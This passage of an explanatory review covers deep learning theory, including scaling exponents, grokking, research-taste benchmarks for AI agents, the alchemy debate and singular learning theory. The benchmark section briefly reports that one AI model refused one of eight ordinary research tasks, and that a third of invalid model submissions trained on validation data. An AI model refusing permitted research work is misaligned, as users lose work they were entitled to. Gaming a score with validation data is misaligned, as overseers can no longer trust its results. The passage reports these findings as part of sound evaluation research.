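L − E ∝ (n*)^(−γ) ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by language models, the measured values are β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325. With these values, ten times as much text should lengthen the usable context by a factor of 3.7 and lower the loss above the floor by 35%. The predicted exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185 ± 0.013. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it is 0.141 ± 0.025.

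They trained GPT-2-style models on increasing amounts of each dataset to measure the exponents. The results appear below with those of the other theories. For text statistics, the measured values are the midpoints of the confidence intervals for fits to the first five points of the loss curve and to all the points used.

| Theory | Test | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
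| Data dimension | Language models, parameters | 0.044 or less | 0.076 |
| Skills by frequency | Artificial task, training steps | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Superposition | Published language models, width | 1 | 0.91 |
| Text statistics | TinyStories, data | 0.185 | 0.186 (5 points), 0.162 (12 points) |
| Text statistics | WikiText, data | 0.141 | 0.144 (5 points), 0.154 (8 points) |

Of these theories, the one based on text statistics comes closest to predicting an unknown number for language. Its formula has no adjustable constant, and the exponents for these datasets were not already well known, as 0.076 was. Cagnetta and colleagues also tested a second prediction, that the loss curves for different context lengths should coincide after rescaling by β and γ. The curves largely coincided.

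Some of the inputs left room for judgment, however. Counting word sequences would take far too much text, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained models, using only three points for WikiText. The correlations in WikiText fell at a different rate beyond 32 tokens, so they fitted β only up to that distance, the range they considered relevant. An engineer could not get the exponent from the text alone, although one well-trained model might replace a whole sweep of training runs.

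The theories are also tested against different exponents. The exponents of 0.076 and 0.083 come from curves with no floor, while the Chinchilla formula includes one and gives about 0.35 for parameters. The theory of skills describes the loss above the floor, so 0.35 seems the better exponent to compare it with. Skill frequencies would then fall as 1/k^1.35, which is just as compatible with the measured power of 1.24 as 1.083 is. For the theory of data dimension, 0.35 would correspond to about 11 dimensions, much further from the measured 90 than the smaller exponents imply.

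Even a correct exponent would not settle most design choices. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may share the same exponent and differ in the constant that multiplies it. An engineer comparing such architectures needs the constant, which the theory does not provide.

### Grokking, lottery tickets and other edge cases

Jeffares and van der Schaar think researchers spend too much effort on special explanations of odd results. One of their examples is grokking. A small network, typically trained on an artificial problem such as arithmetic, gets all its training examples right early on but does badly on new ones until much later, when its test accuracy rises sharply. Another example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed in 2019. According to this hypothesis, a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would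 perform as well if trained alone. To find this "ticket", researchers train the whole network, remove the less important weights, and reset the others to their starting values.

They counted 149 papers at NeurIPS 2024 that mentioned grokking, lottery tickets or double descent, but found little evidence that any of these matters in practical systems. Grokking becomes less extreme as datasets grow, and researchers have produced it on other kinds of data by making the starting weights unusually large. Nobody has a practical way of finding lottery tickets without first training the full network. Double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, perhaps because of regularization.

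Jeffares and van der Schaar want researchers to keep studying these cases. They argue that an explanation of grokking alone has little value even if it is true, because grokking is not a problem engineers need to solve. But a broad theory of training might predict grokking wrongly, which would reveal a flaw in the theory. Double descent, for example, led researchers to reconsider the textbook trade-off between simple and flexible models. Work on grokking also revealed numerical instability in softmax and produced a more stable alternative. Jeffares and van der Schaar also argue that even if nobody can know in advance which research will be useful, a noisy estimate is still better than a random one.

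Simon and colleagues make a stronger case for studying simple systems. Physicists gained much of their intuition from systems they could solve exactly, such as the hydrogen atom, and linear networks and kernel methods are similar cases in deep learning. They also note that thermodynamics grew out of efforts to understand steam engines but went on to explain much more. An explanation of a narrow case may therefore turn out to apply broadly, and it is hard to tell at the start whether it will.

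However, they expect a theory of realistic networks to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this to keep the theory simple. This makes such cases less useful as tests. A failure to predict grokking would count against a theory only if its authors had said beforehand that it covered small networks on artificial problems.

Simple systems are most convincing as counterexamples to general claims. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier showed that uniform convergence can fail to explain good generalization, and a network with two weights showed that sharpness can change without changing the function the network computes. The argument is just as strong even though nobody would deploy either model. A system's simplicity matters much more when the system is used to support a theory, because a mechanism that works in a simple system may be absent or unimportant in a large model.

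### Synthetic tasks as laboratory conditions

Researchers can study a mechanism under controlled conditions by generating the training data themselves. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's series *Physics of Language Models* takes this approach. Its first part, by Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023), uses artificial grammars, whose rules combine small units into larger ones to form sentences. The experimenter knows every rule behind a sentence and can change one while keeping the others fixed, which is impossible with text from the web. Small synthetic experiments also need little enough compute to be repeated with many random seeds.

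Several theories of scaling exponents relied on experiments of this kind. Sharma and Kaplan chose the number of inputs to the teacher network, and Michaud and colleagues set the frequencies of the subtasks. But real data may lack the property the experimenter built in. In Michaud and colleagues' artificial task, a network either solves a subtask or does not, so its losses fall into two clusters. They found no such division in the Pythia models' losses on individual tokens.

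Rankings of architectures on artificial data may not carry over to natural language. Cagnetta and colleagues note that because convolutional networks apply the same operation at every position, they can learn some artificial grammars from less data than transformers, but that this advantage may not hold for natural language. An engineer would have to repeat the comparison on real text.

Experiments on artificial grammars suggested that more data lets a model use longer contexts, but they gave no exponent for natural language. To extend this result to real data, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the same mechanism, measured the correlations and remaining uncertainty in real text, and compared the exponents these implied with those of models trained on that text. Most of their models had about 100 million parameters, and the longest usable context was a few tens of tokens. They say it is still unclear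 whether the same mechanism limits models trained on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

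## Choosing which experiments to run: cost, judgment and AI agents

Cagnetta and colleagues' theory suggests that limited context also holds back the largest models. To test this, researchers would have to train many such models for that purpose alone, which few organizations could afford. Cost similarly limits research on most questions about large networks. Engineers can think of far more changes than they can test, so their progress depends partly on which ones they choose to test.

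### Why most experiments are small

Lourie and colleagues, citing Cottier and others (2025) and Denain and Wu (2026), write that experiments, rather than the final training run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model. When data grows in proportion to model size, one run at Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters takes as much compute as 100 runs at 7 billion or 10,000 at 700 million, so a team that tested its ideas at full size could test very few.

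Small proxy models need more tuning, but one with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single chip. Their greater weakness is that they can miss a gain entirely. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much computation developers saved by switching from the 2020 rule for splitting a compute budget to Chinchilla's. They found that Chinchilla's rule is more efficient only at larger scales. The two rules are about equally efficient at the model sizes used in the 2020 sweep, so an engineer who compared them at those sizes would have seen little reason to switch.

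### Measuring research taste

Researchers call the ability to choose experiments well "research taste". A useful experiment has an uncertain result that would change what the engineer does next. If a change has an even chance of working, a clear test of it provides 1 bit of information. If the engineer is already 95% sure that the change will fail, the same test costs just as much but provides only 0.29 bits on average. It may still be worth running if success would bring a very large gain.

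*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste more broadly, as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It measures experiment design and interpretation on eight tasks, including choosing pretraining data, training language models and making models resist adversarial prompts. On each task, a person or an AI model acts as the Researcher and describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on one H100 chip and reports the results. The Researcher then chooses the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the runs have used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. The Coder is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to minimize the effect of programming skill on the comparison.

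Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience and paid them to read the literature for 4 to 16 hours before they started the tasks. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the time the expert took to reach the lower of the two final scores, divided by the time the model took. If the expert finishes with some score after 40 hours and the model passes that score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a score the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. OpenAI's o1, an older model, had an average multiplier of 0.07, so the best expert needed about 3 hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

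Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks. The comparison favored the humans in one respect, because it set the model's average over six runs per task against the best human attempt. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that fit on one chip and could be scored quickly and reliably, and developers of large models often have neither advantage.

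The compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts', ignoring computation, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. One likely reason is that progress usually slows during a run, so a small gap in the final score can take many hours to close. For the same reason, small differences in loss corresponded to large speedups when researchers compared optimizers.

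In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Its estimated multiplier was still 1.68, but the interval, from 0.76 to 3.81, included 1.

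Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty. None of these, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined published components, as did 72% of the experts' submissions. Another 20% of the experts' submissions followed an existing recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a component. These proportions are uncertain, because Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes to the test setup can produce very different verdicts from a model. A search can still be productive if it only combines existing ideas, as SwiGLU did with a gated unit and the Swish function.

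### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

In TasteVal, a Researcher can recover from a bad guess after seeing the next result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment without that feedback. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AI safety research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In the final test, a model has to say which proposal a researcher preferred in each of 92 pairs.

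The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time. Guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, and Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, so one score at the edge of that range is weak evidence of skill. Better evidence is that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, and made a similar gain when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats, and all the others scored within the range expected from guessing.

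Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%, but only on pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least 2 points apart. Before the discussions and this filtering, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all levels of confidence. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%. If experienced people disagree this much about which proposal is better, a field has good reason to settle such questions by running experiments.

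The models made some errors that the researchers had instructed them to avoid. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

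The two benchmarks give different results even for the same model. Opus 4.8 was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts in TasteVal, with an interval that includes 1, but its score on TASTE was within the range of chance. TasteVal rewards a Researcher for reaching a high score, however it gets there. TASTE rewards agreement with people about proposals that nobody has carried out, in a field where many questions have no agreed measure of success. A model could therefore do badly on TASTE because its judgment is poor or because it differs from the researchers', and the test can't distinguish between the two. TASTE also covers whether a problem is worth solving, which TasteVal leaves out.

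Studies in other fields point to a similar difference. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did much worse on the specific approaches. Under this measure, a good idea scores poorly if nobody published it that year.

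### Loops of edit, train, measure and keep

When a reliable score is available, an agent can run the whole search. It edits the training code or data, trains a model, measures the result, keeps the change if the score improves, and starts again. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used safety benchmarks to decide what to try next. The agent also had to preserve most of the model's general ability.

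The best methods significantly reduced the behaviours they targeted and did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results. The comparison shows that a cheap loop can find methods that experts do not find in a day of work. Eight hours is short for a research project, though, so the researchers might have achieved more with more time.

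An agent that keeps whatever scores best will also keep some changes that scored well by luck. If it tries 100 changes that have no effect, the best of them will typically appear about 2.5 standard deviations better than the baseline, and the apparent gain will vanish on fresh data. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in simulated multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements held in all three.

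Jaffe and Sherburn saw some of this overfitting when they let Opus 4.8 do its own coding. It ran about three times as many training runs as it did with a separate Coder and was slightly more likely to chase noise in the validation scores. Its final efficiency was about the same, 0.80 compared with 0.84, at roughly half the cost. They also checked whether models had broken the rules to raise their scores, and found no such cheating in the final submissions of the four newest models. However, a third of the invalid submissions from all models involved training on the validation data.

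A loop needs a score, and in new research somebody usually has to devise one. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models do without a given score by hiding the scoring method and validation data on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. Both models made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly took its test examples from its own training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people will still have to decide which measures are worth maximizing even if agents do all the maximizing.

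### Whether cheap trials reduce the need for theory

AI agents make the labour of running experiments much cheaper. In TasteVal, an expert's run cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, and a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Chip time cost at most $100 of either total, which is about 1% of the expert's cost and about a third of the agent's. Chips would make up far more of the bill in experiments on large models, and using an agent doesn't make them cheaper. As labour gets cheaper, it therefore becomes more valuable to know which runs to skip, whether from theory or from good guesses.

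Models are getting better at such guesses. Jaffe and Sherburn gave them descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier experiments and scores from the same run, and asked them to predict the next score. They divided each error by the typical change between earlier scores in that run. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Because identical experiments produce different results, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between these two errors.

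They did so without a theorem, using what they had learned in training and the scores they could see. This may be enough to choose the next small experiment, which usually resembles the last few. It is less likely to be enough for a model a thousand times larger, with no results from similar models to learn from. Theory has been most useful to builders when making such jumps in size, for example by providing rules for rescaling learning rates.

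Encouraging a model to think longer also seemed to help. When Jaffe and Sherburn required Opus 5.0 to keep reasoning while experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping a run early. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is also consistent with no improvement.

AI could also reduce the need for trials by producing better theory. Hall and Myers note how quickly it is now solving hard open problems in mathematics. However, a proof about learning helps an engineer only if its assumptions hold for real networks and it predicts something about a training run. Many correct theorems about generalization and optimization have failed to meet one of these conditions, and proving theorems faster would not by itself fix that.

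### What unpublished failures cost

An engineer choosing an experiment benefits from knowing what has already failed elsewhere. When a company keeps its failed runs secret, others pay to repeat them. Because Zhao and colleagues published HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion parameters, readers can avoid that recipe without training anything. Failures that appear only at large scale are the most expensive to rediscover, and researchers with little compute may never be able to find them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms has already benefited developers with large compute budgets more than those with small budgets.

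Secrecy also distorts the published results. Suppose 40 teams test a change with no effect, each using the usual 5% significance level. On average, one of them will see a significant improvement by chance. If only that team publishes, the literature will contain one success and no failures.

Theorists also lose evidence when there is no record of failed runs. With such a record, they could check whether an explanation correctly predicts where a component stops working, without new training. Jaffe and Sherburn could test predictions on 1,173 experiments only because they had kept complete records, including changes that made the score worse. They have not released their tasks, because future models could then learn the answers in training. As a result, outsiders cannot check how much the figure of 2.3 depends on the choice of tasks.

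## The dispute over whether trial and measurement is enough

Even a complete public record of failed runs would not settle whether engineers need a theory to explain the failures. Researchers have argued about this most openly since December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won a prize at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) for an older paper on kernel methods. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy.

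### The alchemy debate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks then at Facebook, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the comparison was insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up complicated ones only once they matter in practice. He also thought the complaint was dangerous. Neural networks often worked well, but researchers had dropped them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, because the networks had no guarantee of convergence. He compared this choice to looking for lost keys under a street light.

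The history of Adam supports LeCun, since engineers seem to have lost little by using it despite its faulty convergence proof. However, Rahimi and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that by rigor they mainly meant better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists run, and they had not asked engineers to wait for proofs. They objected to researchers who tried things until a benchmark score went up and then stopped. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that the problem was one of teaching. Experts build intuitions over many experiments, and newcomers cannot learn these from papers that describe only whole models.

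One of the talk's examples shows why controlled experiments matter. To argue that gradient descent was unstable, Rahimi described a training run that broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague later found that the software had rounded Adam's β₂ from 0.999 to 1. This bug, rather than a property of gradient descent, broke the run, because at step t Adam divides its running average of squared gradients by 1 − β₂ᵗ, which is zero when β₂ is 1.

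Rahimi and Recht also pointed out that engineers adjust their architectures until gradient descent can train them. A faster optimizer may then give a worse test error, because the architecture was chosen to suit the old optimizer. They named batch normalization as a method that worked very well but nobody understood. The following year, Santurkar and colleagues published their noise experiment, which was the kind of work Rahimi and Recht had asked for.

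### Steam engines, propellers and experiments without theory

LeCun's examples of inventions that came first included the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane. The steam engine fits best. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and James Watt greatly improved it in the 1760s. Sadi Carnot published the analysis that led to thermodynamics only in 1824. Carnot showed that the highest possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the two temperatures between which it works. In modern form the limit is

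1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 100 °C and 30 °C can turn at most 19% of its heat into work, and one working between 200 °C and 30 °C at most 36%. Tests of existing engines could not have established a limit for every possible engine.

The researcher Thomas Krendl Gilbert rejected the comparison in an interview with VentureBeat, arguing that older engineering rested on natural science whose mechanisms people already understood. A dam builder can design for a stream or a large river because the same theory covers both. His argument holds for modern dams but only partly for early steam engines. Newcomen relied on what 17th-century experimenters had learned about air pressure, but he had no theory of heat.

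Other items on LeCun's list are weaker. Radio came before information theory but after James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which predicted radio waves. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone built an electronic one. A list of successful inventions also cannot show that a theory will always follow. Alchemists made useful discoveries too, as *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) notes, but they never learned to make gold.

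Tests of aircraft propellers are a closer parallel to ablations and scaling sweeps. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), the engineer and historian Walter Vincenti described tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford between 1916 and 1926. Existing theory could not predict a propeller's performance accurately enough for designers, so Durand and Lesley built a series of model propellers, starting with 48, that varied in features such as pitch, blade width and blade shape. They measured each model in a wind tunnel under a range of conditions. Vincenti called this method parameter variation and argued that it produces a kind of knowledge in its own right. It gives designers organized data to use without a theory of why one blade performs better than another.

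The method still needed some theory to connect a model to a full-size propeller. If V is the air speed, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter, propellers of the same shape should have the same efficiency when they have the same value of

J = V/(nD)

A full-size propeller 2.7 metres across that turns 25 times a second at an air speed of 54 metres per second has a J of 0.8. A model 0.9 metres across has the same J if it turns at the same rate in air moving at 18 metres per second. But the rule assumes that the air's viscosity and compressibility make little difference. The full-size blade tips move around the circle at about 212 metres per second and the model's at about 71. As tip speeds get closer to the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second, compressibility starts to reduce efficiency, and engineers would not see this loss in tests of the slower model.

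In deep learning, muP serves a similar purpose to J by relating the settings of a small network to those of a large one. Aeronautical engineers knew the equations of air flow and could list the effects they were leaving out, but nobody has such a list for neural networks. Developers found only by experiment that batch size, weight decay and the number of tokens per parameter also change the best learning rate.

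The philosopher Ian Hacking defended experiment more generally in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). He denied that experiments exist only to test theories, and gave many cases in which an observation came long before its explanation. Robert Brown studied the constant jiggling of tiny particles in water in 1827, and Albert Einstein explained it in 1905. In deep learning, Cohen and colleagues measured the edge of stability before Damian and colleagues explained it. Hacking did not claim that experiment always comes first. His argument supports Rahimi as much as LeCun, because it concerns experiments that reveal a stable phenomenon, and an engineer who learns only that one change raised one score has not found such a phenomenon.

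### The Bitter Lesson

LeCun defended building things before understanding them. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that trying to use one's understanding can even hold a field back. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), claimed that general methods that use large amounts of computation eventually beat methods with built-in human knowledge. The essay's main cases are these:

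| Field | Built-in knowledge | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | the special structure of the game | massive search, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | special features of the game | search, with learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | statistical models, then deep learning |
| Computer vision | edges and other hand-designed features | deep neural networks |

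Sutton argues that the computing power available hardly changes during a typical research project, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a system. Over a longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and the added knowledge makes the system harder to scale up.

Sutton's essay argues against building in knowledge about chess or speech, not against a theory of learning, whereas muP concerns the training process and helps engineers use more computation. Sutton acknowledges that vision networks still use convolution, so built-in structure has not disappeared completely. His examples are also cases in which the general method won, and he does not count how often it lost.

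Many developers cite the essay as a reason to scale up language models. Anna Rogers, in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, replies that these models depend on human knowledge more than ever, because people wrote the text they are trained on. A Go program can generate as many games as it needs, but people have to write high-quality text. Rogers compares choosing training data to suit particular benchmarks with the old practice of writing rules by hand. When Patel put the question to Sutton in 2025, in *Richard Sutton*, Sutton answered that language models use massive computation but also put in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, language models would be the next example in the table's middle column.

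### Shared data, code and benchmarks

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the field's speed to three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun, and competing on a public task with a numerical score. Together they let a researcher reproduce someone else's result within minutes, change something and see whether the score improves. Donoho calls this frictionless reproducibility and argues that all three practices are necessary. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, had shared data and a score, but competitors did not have to share code, so others could not build directly on their work.

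In psychology, by contrast, a large study cited in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) found that 38% of the shared code was unusable and only 31% of the analyses could be reproduced.

Donoho even suggests that deep learning may not have been essential, because other methods might have improved as much with the same investment. In earlier decades, public challenges had brought systems for recognizing faces, fingerprints and voices to human level without deep learning. He also cites a different architecture that could have matched the network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest started the boom. But matching one result does not show that a method would have kept improving. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with computation, so two methods that perform equally well at one scale can perform very differently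 at another.

The account is also complicated by the fact that recent progress has stayed fast even though OpenAI and other leading developers keep much of their code and data private. These companies may get the same benefits by sharing internally, but that would mean fast progress no longer requires public openness.

Donoho acknowledges that a competition alone may not produce lasting knowledge, since a set of random tweaks can win a close contest by chance. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, criticizes both the pursuit of benchmark scores and theorems about idealized networks. The paper proposes that researchers start from an idea about a mechanism, derive a visible "signature" that it should leave in a real network, and design an experiment to look for it. For example, the neural tangent kernel implies that a wide network should follow its linear approximation early in training, and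 that the match should improve with width and fade as features change. Other researchers tested this by training image networks and their linear approximations and comparing the two. Such an experiment can show where a theory applies even if the network never gets the top score on a benchmark.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues agree with Donoho that shared benchmarks drove much of the progress, but write that training large models "remains more alchemy than science". They offer five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging, which they propose to call learning mechanics. Mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects, and this theory would describe how gradients move a network's parameters. It would make average-case predictions rather than give worst-case guarantees.

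| Evidence | Example in deep learning | Parallel in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Some simplified networks have exact solutions | linear networks, kernel regression | the hydrogen atom |
| Very large networks become simpler | infinite width or depth | the ideal gas |
| Simple laws fit overall measurements | scaling laws, the edge of stability | Kepler's laws of planetary motion |
| Theorists can separate the effects of some hyperparameters | muP | the Reynolds number, which indicates whether flow is turbulent |
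| Different systems behave alike | similar internal representations | different materials behaving alike near a phase transition |

Linear networks, which lack activation functions, show what an exact solution can reveal. Suppose that two weights have to learn a pattern of strength s, with loss ½(s − w₁w₂)². If the weights start equal and the steps are tiny, their product a changes at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

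The product grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at s. Starting from 0.01, it reaches half its final value after 0.75 units of time when s is 4, and after 2.3 units when s is 1. For suitable data and starting weights, a large linear network learns each independent pattern along its own such curve, so it learns strong patterns before weak ones. The equation does not cover ordinary networks, but they too often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

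The work on hyperparameters includes rules for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes. With plain gradient descent on batches, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps often leaves training nearly unchanged. For Adam and similar optimizers, theorists derived that the learning rate should instead grow as the square root of the batch size.

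Evidence that different models behave alike comes mostly from comparing them after training. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can produce nearly identical images from the same noise even when their architectures differ. As language models improve, their internal representations become more like those of vision models. Simon and colleagues caution that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

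Some of these five lines support the conclusion more strongly than others. Engineers can use the rules for width and batch size to choose settings before a run. Scaling laws and similar representations show that there are regularities to explain, but they do not yet explain them. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict scaling exponents across realistic settings. They also list as an open problem why Adam and Muon train language models better than plain gradient descent.

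Much of the theory also assumes the Discretization Hypothesis, which holds that a real network roughly approximates an infinite one, as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. If so, making the network finite should save computation but generally worsen performance. A general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute the hypothesis.

They set seven requirements for a finished theory. It should

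- start from the training procedure itself (fundamental);
- make exact numerical statements (mathematical);
- pass simple, repeatable experiments (predictive);
- cover training, internal representations and final weights together (comprehensive);
- give simple insight (intuitive);
- reduce tuning, help design datasets and support safety work (useful);
- state where it stops applying (humble).

No current theory meets them all. For example, muP is useful but covers only width, and the central flow predicts whole training runs, but only for small networks trained on full batches.

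Simon and colleagues also answer the objection that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that large networks are recent, experiments on them are quick, and major sciences usually took decades to develop. This is reasonable, although the same reply could be used to excuse any further delay. Another objection is that language models are too complicated, and they reply that theories of separate parts can help before anyone can explain the whole. Hyperparameter transfer is a good example. Others object that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that equations about weights cannot capture it. Simon and colleagues compare their theory to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology, and they expect researchers to need all three.

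Another objection is that AI will work out the theory before people do. They answer that theory is already useful, that progress will probably come from people working with AI, and that people overseeing AI systems will need a theory they can understand. The prediction that AI will not work out the theory alone is the least certain part of this answer, given how quickly AI is solving open problems in mathematics.

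### Chan's criticism and partial change of mind

The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan was not convinced by the paper. In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan wrote that it made a better case that some theory will exist than that the theory will be broad or useful. Chan said that theorists have mostly explained results that experimenters already had, and that the main exception, muP, can also be found by experiment or from a toy network. Engineers had told Chan that theories of this kind did not help them with language models. Chan also thought the title was too ambitious, because learning mechanics does not try to work out which algorithm a particular network has learned.

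A few days later, Chan withdrew part of this in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Chan had thought muP was the work of one exceptional researcher, Greg Yang, but found on rereading the literature that it grew out of earlier studies at Google Brain. A team there had calculated how signals pass forwards and backwards through a wide network with random weights, and Yang's theorems extended that method to training. Research is better evidence of a developing science when each result builds on the last and experiments confirm the predictions than when it produces a single success.

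Chan still doubted that theorists could explain why trained networks generalize, why particular architectures work or which features a network will learn. Chan also still considered the random-label experiment and Nagarajan and Kolter's result serious evidence against the older bounds. Chan's change of mind therefore concerns the theory of very wide networks, whose main practical success is still muP.

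### Theories of data and singular learning theory

One reader of Chan's review drew a different lesson from the gap between theory and practice. The reader argued that theorists now understand the learning process fairly well, so their difficulty with language models suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. A good theory of training would show which abilities have to come from the structure of text, just as knowing how a single neuron works tells a biologist which features of the brain must come from the way neurons are organized.

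Chan replied that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that the data matter, so the newer mathematics deserved little credit for showing it. Theorems that no learner can do well on every possible dataset also show that the learner's built-in biases matter as much as the data. And a theory of data might be no more useful than the existing theories. Simon and colleagues want both kinds of theory. The best evidence for including the data is Cagnetta and colleagues' prediction of scaling exponents, which used measured correlations in text. But they also had to make an assumption about training, that a network quickly learns everything it can from the available context.

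Jesse Hoogland proposed another route. Hoogland (2023), in *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'*, dismissed most existing work as studying the wrong quantities and favoured singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It starts from the fact that many settings of a network's parameters can compute the same function. The theory measures how much room a solution takes up among all the possible settings. As a tolerance ε shrinks, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as

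volume ∝ ε^λ

where λ is called the learning coefficient. With two parameters and the loss θ₁² + θ₂², the settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just θ₁², the second parameter makes no difference, and within a fixed range the settings form a strip whose area is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. When ε becomes 100 times smaller, the disc shrinks by a factor of 100 but the strip only by a factor of 10.

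Bayesian learning gives every setting a probability based on how well it fits the data. With n examples, it approximately favours the region of settings with the smallest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the loss there. Suppose that a simple solution has a loss 0.02 higher than a complicated one but a λ that is 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, its extra loss costs 20 and its lower λ saves 69, so the simple solution wins. With 10,000 examples, the cost is 200 and the saving only 92, and the complicated solution wins. The theory can therefore account for both a preference for simple solutions and a sudden switch to more complicated ones as the data grow.

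This might explain the preference for simplicity that Wilson called an open question. But engineers train networks by gradient descent, not by Bayesian learning. The formula also leaves out smaller terms, and readers discussing Chan's second essay disagreed about whether these are negligible when a network has more parameters than training examples. Even if they are negligible, the formula shows that networks favour certain functions, not that those functions are right for photographs or language.

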